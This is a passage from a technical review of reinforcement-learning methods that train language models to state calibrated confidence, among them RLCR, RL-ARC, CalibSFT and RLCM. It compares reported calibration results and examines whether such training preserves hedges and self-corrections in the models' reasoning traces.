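|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
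| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Plain RL | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Plain RL plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The plain RL model's ECE is the same as its error rate, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, as one would expect given that its stated confidence was almost always between 90% and 100%. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell during training only because it got more answers right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this model, since it was never trained to state a confidence and was only prompted for one afterwards.

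The classifier, a second full-size language model trained to predict whether the first one's answer is right, is a fairer comparison. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but separated right from wrong answers less well on the other datasets. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but again transferred less well.

#### What the average of 0.21 conceals

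On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR was sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. Its ECE was only 0.06 on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its ECE was 0.34 and its accuracy was 12.1%, so it was overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.30 and its accuracy was 91.3%, so it must have been mostly underconfident, because accuracy that high leaves little room for overconfidence. The plain RL model had a much lower ECE there, 0.09, but only because it claimed near-certainty on a dataset where about nine in ten answers are right.

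The gain also depends on the starting model. In the same team's runs on HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct ended with an ECE of 0.09 under RLCR, compared with 0.38 under plain RL. The improvement was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, which ended with 0.23 under RLCR and 0.36 under plain RL.

### Does reasoning about uncertainty help?

RLCR changes the reward and also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. To separate the two, Damani and colleagues tested the trained models with and without the analysis:

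| Model and test prompt | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, ECE | Tokens per response, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Plain RL, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Plain RL, without analysis | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

The analysis helped both models, but the choice of reward mattered much more. This comparison removed the analysis only at test time, so the RLCR model had still written one while learning to state its confidence. The guessing game is a closer test of what happens without the analysis, because the team left it out of training too. The Brier-trained model still reached an ECE of 0.02, though on a much simpler task.

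The team also tested whether the analysis contains information that the solution lacks. They trained classifiers to predict correctness, some from the plain RL model's outputs and others from RLCR outputs with the stated confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR text, but at 7 billion parameters the two did about equally well. This is probably because a large classifier can detect signs of errors from the solution alone, while a small one needs the analysis. The solutions also came from different models, so the analysis isn't the only difference between the two sets of outputs.

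In one published example, a model's analysis led to a reasonable confidence score for the wrong reason. Five friends have watched 91 films between them, counting shared films once for each viewer, and the problem asks how many different films they saw. The model accounted for repeats of the films that all five had watched but didn't subtract the repeats within two smaller groups, so it answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis expressed doubt about the phrase "Every other movie they watched was different" but missed this mistake. The model then gave a confidence of 0.6, which was more reasonable than certainty.

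To get more specific analyses, the team first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration error in mathematics fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its trace and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

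### Other things to reward

Later methods differ mainly in which confidence they score. The confidence-margin method from Wang, Zuo and colleagues uses a probe's estimate. *C2GSPG* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2025) uses the probability the model gives its own response, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence.

Without calibration training, a model's token probabilities can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. When Damani and colleagues averaged the plain RL model's probabilities over the tokens of each answer, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly above RLCR's, but the ECE was 0.36. The reasoning trace has usually reached an answer before the model writes it out, so the answer tokens are likely whether or not the reasoning was right.

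#### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two numbers, one for its answer and one for the reasoning behind it. The reward starts with the RLCR formula and subtracts a further penalty:

- If the answer is right, the penalty is a weight times the squared difference between the two confidences.
- If the answer is wrong, the penalty is a second weight times the square of the confidence in the reasoning.

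The aim is to stop a model from being sure of an answer when it doesn't trust the reasoning. But with the extra terms, reporting its true confidence in the answer no longer earns a model exactly the highest expected reward. If both weights are 0.5 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the best report works out to about 54% for the answer and 32% for the reasoning. The reward therefore encourages some underconfidence, which is useful when a model's main fault is overconfidence.

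After training on mathematics, the models scored as follows. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on mathematics and the second is ECE on unfamiliar tasks:

| Starting model | Plain RL | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.50 | 54.8%, 0.20 | 56.5%, 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 0.48 | 66.0%, 0.22 | 66.1%, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5%, 0.53 | 52.1%, 0.28 | 56.7%, 0.19 |

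RLCR lowered the distilled model's accuracy by more than seven points in these runs, so the original finding that RLCR barely reduces accuracy doesn't hold for every starting model. RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy.

In the ablation (a test that removes parts of a method in turn), Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.15 with only the penalty for wrong answers, slightly better than with both penalties, and 0.21 with only the penalty for right answers, no better than RLCR. In theory, penalizing only wrong answers should leave the answer confidence unchanged, because the model could avoid the penalty by always reporting zero confidence in its reasoning. Perhaps the model tends to raise and lower the two confidence scores together, so lowering its confidence in the reasoning also lowers its confidence in the answer.

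Despite its name, the reasoning confidence is a single overall judgment and doesn't score individual statements in the reasoning. Behavioral Calibration, another method that Lee and Lee tested, combines confidences that the model states throughout its reasoning. Its ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.31 for Qwen3-8B. This method also uses only numerical confidences, so the model gets no reward for adding words like "perhaps".

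#### Faithful confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) pursue a different goal, which they call faithful calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence should match its own uncertainty. They estimate that uncertainty by sampling many responses and checking how consistent they are. By this measure, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and claims 100% confidence would be perfectly faithful, despite being completely miscalibrated. To limit this problem, their reward also includes terms for correctness and ordinary calibration.

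The model attaches a number to each sentence of its response. A sentence counts as faithful if the number is close enough to the consistency estimate. The model then predicts what share of its sentences is faithful, and the accuracy of this prediction sets how strongly RL reinforces the response:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than its group's average, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If three of its four sentences are faithful, a prediction of 95% gives Z = 0.96 and a factor of 1.96, while a prediction of 25% gives Z = 0.75 and a factor of 1.75. A response with a poor self-assessment therefore still gets most of the boost, and much of the effect is to give faithful responses more weight.

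On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary RL, which used the rewards alone, and to 0.84 with the scaling added. Qwen3-8B fell from 0.54 to 0.51 with ordinary RL but reached 0.83 with the scaling. The improvement of up to 63% over ordinary RL reported in the abstract matches the Qwen result. The gain for Llama was about 9%.

RL trains only the numerical confidence scores. In a second stage without RL, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the response to include hedges from a list suited to each sentence's score. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues kept the wording out of RL partly because RL tends to narrow a model's output and their measure doesn't penalize repeating the same hedge.

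### When the stated number hardly moves

A reward for honest confidence works only if the model tries different confidence levels. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward on trivia questions, using 32 rollouts per question. None of their configurations changed the stated confidence. In the longest run (437 steps), average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. ECE varied between 0.12 and 0.22 and was lowest when accuracy was highest, as it would be if the model always stated the same confidence.

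The team describes these runs as lightly tuned, so they don't rule out RLCR working on this model. But the model's internal state did contain the information needed to state confidence accurately. A probe that read this state just before the answer had an ECE of 0.015 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. Xi and colleagues used the probe to score the model's own traces, replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned on the edited traces. This lowered ECE to 0.031 when they started from the checkpoint that RL had failed to change.

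#### A narrow range at the start

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo-3-7B before any further RL. Most of the time, all three models gave one of a few high confidence values, even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

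Rare confidence values have the same problem as rare words: RL gives them little push. In a simplified model of the choice, the push towards a value is:

probability of stating it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, but states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other. The Brier reward is clearly higher on average for 30%, but the push towards it is only about 0.004. If the model gave the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.11, or 25 times as large. About seven in ten groups of 32 rollouts also wouldn't contain the 30% value.

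When the team trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell, but it still stated only a few confidence values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder MinervaMath than on MATH-500, yet average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper reports that AUROC didn't rise during training and concludes that the model had only shifted between a few dominant values, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the model did learn this to some extent, since its final AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the starting model and 0.73 after plain RL.

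Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before RL to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses per question and give each a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still matches the success rate of 0.6. They then pick equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

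| RLCR on Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CalibSFT | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| With CalibSFT | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Average accuracy rose slightly, and CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC for four other RL methods. This is good evidence that the narrow starting range is part of the problem. That range could also explain why RLCR helped Damani's Qwen3-8B less than Qwen2.5-7B, although nobody has compared the two models' starting ranges.

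In a rare test of RL on confidence in words, from the same paper, Wang, Luo and colleagues had the model report "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number. Without CalibSFT, the words had a higher ECE than two-decimal probabilities in mathematics (0.18 against 0.14). On other tasks they had a lower ECE (0.24 against 0.33) but separated right from wrong answers less well. The model gives these labels in a fixed field at the end, so the result concerns a coarser confidence scale, not the hedges in a reasoning trace.

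Better training doesn't remove every kind of overconfidence. Xi and colleagues shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions and found some on which the model picked the same wrong answer in every order. On those questions, all their confidence measures, including the probe, stayed high, at 0.65 or above.

### A calibrated number after a confident trace

The RLCR reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so hedges in the trace don't change it. In the published sample from the guessing game, the Brier-trained model's entire trace is "Analyzing the frequency of each arm" (the options are called arms). The model then picks option 1 with a confidence of only 0.25, though it expressed no doubt in the trace.

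A model's final confidence score can also contradict the confidence stated in its reasoning trace. Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, a fine-tuning method that applies a Brier-style loss only to the final score. About 22% of the fine-tuned model's responses also stated a confidence within the trace, and in 28.0% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model. One trace ended with "The confidence here is maybe around 60%", but the final score was 20.

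Even when a model's wording agrees with its stated confidence, the same wording may fit many different numbers. In one of the traces that Xi and colleagues edited for training, the model names York as the UK's first European City of Culture (it was Glasgow), writes that it isn't completely sure, and gives a confidence of 85. The researchers changed the number to 66 and nothing else. A judge model then removed traces whose tone clashed with the new number, but it kept this one.

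To test whether an RLCR model still hedges while it works on a problem, researchers have to count hedges only in the trace before the answer. The longer of the two RLCR prompts instructs the model to list plausible uncertainties in the analysis section, so words like "might" will be common there.

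## Does calibration training preserve the words without rewarding them?

In the only experiment known to have counted self-correction phrases, calibration training kept them at roughly their original rate per token, while plain GRPO made them much rarer. But the calibrated model wrote fewer hedges and fewer admissions of ignorance per rollout than either the starting model or the GRPO model. The experiment does not establish whether the calibration reward preserved the self-corrections.

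Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM), a method from Wang and colleagues, rewards a model for writing traces in which a probe can distinguish the points where the model already has the answer from the points where it doesn't. The reward does not directly depend on whether the model uses any particular word.

### How RLCM turns a trace into a reward

The model writes an ordinary rollout, and the training program cuts its trace at several points. At each cut, the program closes the trace and adds a sentence that begins "If I were to give the final answer now", so the model must answer without further reasoning. The model answers four times per cut, and Y is the share of correct answers. Y estimates whether the text so far already supports the right answer, not the chance that the model would reach it by continuing.

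At the same cut, the two-layer probe reads the model's internal state and outputs a confidence C between 0 and 1. Training moves C towards Y, and it continues throughout the RL run because the model keeps changing. This training doesn't alter the model.

The margin compares the probe's confidence at the two kinds of cut:

margin = (mean C where Y is at least 0.5) − (mean C where Y is below 0.5)

If a trace has no cuts of one kind, that mean counts as zero. The full reward is then:

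reward = answer reward + 0.1 × margin

The answer reward is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Here is an invented trace with four cuts and a right answer:

| Cut | Y (share of forced answers that are right) | C (probe's confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 |

The mean confidence is 0.8 at the last two cuts and 0.25 at the first two, so the margin is 0.55. At a weight of 0.1, the margin adds 0.055, for a total reward of 1.055.

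RLCM rewards confidence only for being higher where the trace is closer to an answer. Wang and colleagues chose this weaker requirement after varying the weight of a Brier reward, which requires exact numbers, and finding a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The margin therefore doesn't itself favour accurate numbers. Adding 0.1 to all four confidences in the table would leave it at 0.55, and at the third cut a confidence of 1 would earn more reward than the accurate 0.75. The accuracy of C has to come from the probe's training. The reward encourages text that leaves the model in states the probe can distinguish.

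#### Where the extra reward has an effect

The paper calls its method process supervision, but GRPO still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The cuts change only the size of that advantage, so a well-placed "wait" gets no separate credit.

A weight of 0.1 makes the margin look minor, and in a group with both right and wrong answers it is. Right and wrong answers there differ by 2 points of reward, while two margins can add a difference of at most 0.2. But if all the answers in a group are right, the margin is the only thing that separates the rollouts:

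| Rollout | Margin | Total reward | Advantage in plain GRPO | Advantage in RLCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.09 | 0 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.07 | 0 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | 1.03 | 0 | −1.34 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages in such a group the same at any weight, as it does with a small length penalty. This may be why varying the weight between 0.05 and 0.5 had little effect. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed between 48.2% and 50.0%, and ECE between 0.061 and 0.077.

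These groups are common. With six rollouts per problem, as in this experiment, a problem that the model solves either 90% or 10% of the time produces a unanimous group about half of the time. RLCM therefore differs from plain GRPO mostly on problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. If every cut already supports the right answer, the margin is the mean confidence, so the most confident-looking trace scores highest, whereas the least confident-looking trace scores highest if no cut supports the right answer.

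### Calibration improved, but not everywhere

The main runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same distilled model as in the conflicting GRPO results. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is ECE minus the overconfident part:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Part from overconfidence | Part from underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 54.3% | 0.101 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
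| GRPO | 62.1% | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| RLCM | 61.8% | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.055 |

RLCM nearly matched GRPO's accuracy and had a clearly lower calibration error. It improved expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly over the starting model, because it halved overconfidence but added some underconfidence.

In the GRPO row, average overconfidence barely changed, and the whole rise in ECE came from underconfidence. This doesn't fit the common claim that RL on correctness makes models overconfident. Overconfidence grew only on AIME, from 0.089 to 0.108 on the 2024 problems and from 0.155 to 0.195 on the 2025 ones. It fell on AMC and OlympiadBench, and the model showed none on MATH-500 before or after training.

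On tasks outside mathematics, GRPO made the model much less overconfident. The overconfident part of ECE fell from 0.263 to 0.050 on the science questions of GPQA, from 0.336 to 0.147 on the logic questions of LogiQA, and from 0.182 to 0.004 on the coding problems of LiveCodeBench. The narrower claim about hard mathematics may not hold for other models either. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO lowered ECE on AIME 2025 from 0.169 to 0.132, and RLCM lowered it to 0.056.

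On AMC, RLCM had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than GRPO (0.070 against 0.045), although the paper describes it as consistently reducing calibration error relative to GRPO. The rival calibration methods, RLCR and C2GSPG, had average ECEs of 0.189 and 0.232, both worse than the model before any RL. These averages may not be directly comparable with the others, because RLCR's confidence was a number the model stated and C2GSPG's came from token probabilities, while the other models' confidence came from a probe.

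The probes also received unequal training. RLCM's probe trained alongside the model for 600 steps, during which the model generated about 115,000 rollouts. The team trained probes for the starting model and the GRPO model afterwards, on 640 rollouts from 80 problems. A probe trained on so little data could easily be miscalibrated on a new benchmark, so some of RLCM's advantage may come from its probe.

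The paper comes closest to testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones when it compares two ways of voting among several rollouts, one with equal weights and one with votes weighted by confidence. Weighting by confidence raised RLCM's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% and GRPO's from 71.9% to 72.3%. Weighting by RLCR's stated confidence lowered its accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5%. RLCM's confidence was therefore the most useful for choosing between attempts at the same problem, though its gain was a modest 1.5 points.

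#### Rewarding the end or the middle of a trace

RLCM changes two things about the usual confidence reward. It scores several points in the trace instead of only the end, and it uses a margin instead of a Brier penalty. An ablation varied these separately, with a probe trained during RL in all four versions. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

| Reward | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
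|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty, end only | 56.4%, 0.200 | 49.6%, 0.224 | 36.6%, 0.317 |
| Margin, end only | 52.6%, 0.126 | 45.6%, 0.122 | 32.8%, 0.201 |
| Brier penalty, several cuts | 54.9%, 0.100 | 49.3%, 0.064 | 35.0%, 0.171 |
| Margin, several cuts (RLCM) | 56.0%, 0.068 | 49.2%, 0.061 | 36.0%, 0.123 |

Scoring several cuts made the larger difference. With the Brier penalty, it lowered ECE on AIME 2024 from 0.224 to 0.064. That left almost no room for the margin to improve calibration there, but the margin helped on the other two benchmarks.

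The "margin, end only" version isn't an exact counterpart of RLCM. It rewards confidence in right answers but doesn't penalize confidence in wrong ones, whereas RLCM subtracts the confidence at unsolved points. This difference may partly explain why the "margin, end only" version did worse.

The version in the top row had a higher ECE on all three benchmarks than plain GRPO (0.096, 0.108 and 0.195), even though its Brier penalty at the end of the trace should improve calibration and plain GRPO had no confidence reward. Differences between the probes could explain this. A run of plain GRPO with a probe trained alongside it and a margin weight of zero would settle the question, but the ablation doesn't include one. Since the probe doesn't alter the model, this would be an ordinary GRPO run with a fairer probe. It would also provide a second GRPO model in which to count words.

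### Two counts that don't quite agree

Wang and colleagues report in their main text that RLCM largely preserved all three categories of phrases, based on rates per token on AIME 2025. In the appendix, which gives counts per rollout, RLCM preserved only self-correction phrases.

Shorter traces could explain the lower count of hedges per rollout, but length affects every category equally. In this invented case, traces become 20% shorter:

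| | Tokens per rollout | Self-corrections per rollout | Hedges per rollout | Self-corrections per 1,000 tokens | Hedges per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 7,000 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| After RL, both rates unchanged | 5,600 | 56 | 56 | 10 | 10 |
| After RL, self-corrections per rollout unchanged | 5,600 | 70 | 56 | 12.5 | 10 |

If hedges and self-corrections per token had both held steady, self-corrections per rollout would have fallen along with hedges per rollout. According to the appendix, they didn't. If they stayed the same while hedges fell, hedges became rarer relative to self-corrections, and that ratio is the same whether both are counted per token or per rollout.

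So normalization can explain only part of the disagreement. The word "largely" allows for a modest shift, and the paper names no benchmark for the counts per rollout, which may come from different problems. The reading that best fits both counts is that RLCM kept self-correction but reduced hedges and admissions of ignorance by an amount that depends on the unit. Per rollout, plain GRPO left the model with more hedges and admissions of ignorance than calibration training did.

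The paper interprets both counts as favorable. The main text takes the preserved words as evidence that calibration fits the starting model's way of reasoning. The appendix takes the missing hedges as evidence that the calibration gains are "reflected in reasoning content". Both results are weak tests of the idea because either could have been presented as a success. Fewer hedges could mean that the model had less to be uncertain about, or that it expressed less of its uncertainty.

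#### How much the counts can support

The named benchmark has only 30 problems. Running each one 32 times gave 960 traces per model, but a few problems on which a model keeps repeating "wait" could still dominate an average. The paper shows the counts in charts without error bars, and each model comes from a single training run. No other team seems to have repeated the comparison.

AIME 2025 is also the mathematics benchmark on which the starting model did worst, solving 29.3% of the problems. If RLCM favours confident-looking traces on easy problems and doubtful-looking ones on hard problems, expressions of uncertainty would be most likely to survive on a hard benchmark. Counts on MATH-500, where the model is right almost nine times in ten, might show that they became less common.

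There are no counts for RLCR, C2GSPG, the ablation models or the Qwen3-4B runs. The result covers only one reward applied to one distilled model, so it doesn't show what calibration training does in general.

### What could have kept the self-corrections?

Wang and colleagues suggest that calibration "naturally aligns with the base model's verbalized reasoning patterns". *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives this some support. It used GRPO to train a model's stated confidence, which lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. It concludes that the pretrained model already had the relevant signal, and that training made the stated confidence reflect that signal better without replacing the model's way of reasoning.

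That would explain why a calibration reward on its own leaves the wording alone. But RLCM also includes the same kind of reward for correct answers as the GRPO run, in which self-corrections became much rarer. If the reward for correctness caused that loss, the margin must have counteracted it rather than having no effect on the wording.

#### Doubt that the probe can read

The margin could still reward doubt in the right place. In their paper on strategic information allocation, Kim and colleagues argue that writing a doubt down makes the model's internal assessment recoverable from the text. Suppose that adding "Wait, is that correct?" before the second cut in the worked trace lowered the probe's confidence there from 0.3 to 0.1. The margin would rise from 0.55 to 0.65, and GRPO would favour that rollout over an otherwise identical one without the question.

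The same theory also gives a reason for scepticism. The probe reads the model's internal state, which on Kim's account contains the assessment whether or not the model puts it into words. Unexpressed doubt might therefore lower C just as well.

This mechanism also wouldn't protect every doubt. If a needless "maybe" before the last cut lowered the probe's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, the margin would drop to 0.35. The reward should therefore keep doubts that come before the model has the answer and remove those that come after. Researchers could check this by counting phrases separately before and after the first cut at which Y reaches 0.5. They could also delete individual markers from a trace and see whether the probe's confidence changes.

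#### A denser reward

Perhaps what the reward measures matters less than how often it gives rollouts different scores. Any extra score that varied within unanimous groups might change which words survive training, even if it had nothing to do with confidence.

A related method nearly removes the probe from the comparison. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also cut traces and force answers, but they use the share of right answers directly. They take six cuts, multiply the shares by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and subtract the total from the rollout's advantage. Early right answers therefore lower the advantage, and late ones raise it.

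Though it uses nearly the same measurements, this reward can favour the opposite kind of trace. Assume an accurate probe and a weight of 1 for the second method:

| Share of right forced answers at the six cuts | RLCM's margin | Change in advantage from Gai's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.83 | +0.85 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

RLCM gives more reward to the trace that had the answer from the start, while the other method gives more to the one that worked towards it. If both methods preserved self-corrections, density would explain that better than calibration.

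Gai and colleagues found that such a reward can change a trace a great deal. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. On the harder version, accuracy was 19.1% with plain GRPO and 61.1% with their method. Some of their plain RL checkpoints stopped writing out reasoning and gave only the final equation, which would remove every marker.

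Their method also changed what a model wrote without rewarding the change. The team added misleading hints to mathematics problems and checked whether the traces acknowledged them. On AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model acknowledged the hints 22.2% of the time after their training and 15.2% after plain GRPO. As in the RLCM finding, a reward based on points within the trace had a side effect on its wording. But both figures come from trained models, so they don't show whether the method preserved a habit of acknowledging hints or added one.

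Lee and Lee report something similar for RL-ARC, their calibration method. According to a judge model, it reduced "shallow reasoning" more than plain RL or RLCR did, though the reward does not score the reasoning. They warn that the judge makes errors. Better reasoning can also come with either more or less hedging.

#### Length and chance

Counting per token removes the most direct effect of trace length, but not all of it. In closely related distilled models, "wait" appears more often per token in unfinished responses than in finished ones. If RLCM produced more long traces than GRPO did, its rate of self-correction would be higher for that reason alone. We can't rule this out, because Wang and colleagues report neither the average trace length nor the share of traces that reached the 8,000-token limit. A difference in accuracy can't explain much, since the two models solved 36.0% and 37.3%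 of the AIME 2025 problems.

Chance is harder to dismiss. In the other GRPO experiment on this starting model, which had no calibration reward, Kim and colleagues found slightly more uncertainty markers after training, so these markers can survive without that reward. Wang's GRPO run may have reduced self-correction more than the same training usually would, in which case RLCM had less to counteract than it seems. The two teams' settings differ too much to tell whether this happened.

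The easiest next step would be to count phrases in the ablation models' outputs, if the checkpoints still exist. If all four versions kept self-correction phrases, any reward for confidence might be enough to preserve them. If only the two versions with several cuts kept them, the denser measurement would be the more likely cause.

A new run could separate the effects of calibration and reward density more cleanly. Researchers would calculate the margins as usual but shuffle them among the rollouts for each problem before adding them to the reward. The model would get rewards of the same size and frequency, but they would carry no information about its confidence. If self-corrections survived, calibration wouldn't be the reason. Running GRPO, RLCM and the shuffled version with at least three random seeds each would show how much the counts vary between runs.

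### Keeping words and bringing them back

The starting model already wrote self-corrections often, and RLCM preserved them. This doesn't show that calibration training can restore self-corrections to a model that has lost them, or introduce them to a model that never had them.

Introducing expressions of uncertainty into a model that lacks them is the hardest case. RLCM has the same limit as the outcome-only runs in which Kou and colleagues almost never saw "wait" appear in models that lacked it. Even if writing down a doubt would widen the margin, RLCM could not reward it because no rollout would contain one.

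A model that has lost most of its self-corrections is a more promising candidate for restoring them than one that never wrote them, because a few would still appear in its rollouts. One could test this by continuing to train the GRPO model in which the phrases became rare, once with RLCM and once with more GRPO. If self-corrections returned only under RLCM, that would be evidence that RLCM can restore them, and it would make it less likely that RLCM's original result was luck.

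Counting uncertainty phrases in the existing Qwen3-4B-Instruct runs could give a first hint without new training. This model isn't a distilled reasoning model, so it may have started with far fewer of these phrases. If they stayed rare after RLCM, the large drop in its calibration error on AIME 2025 would show that a model's confidence can become more reliable without more written doubt. If they became common, they would need to be counted in the GRPO version's outputs too, because plain GRPO also added them to Qwen3-8B's outputs when its thinking mode was off.
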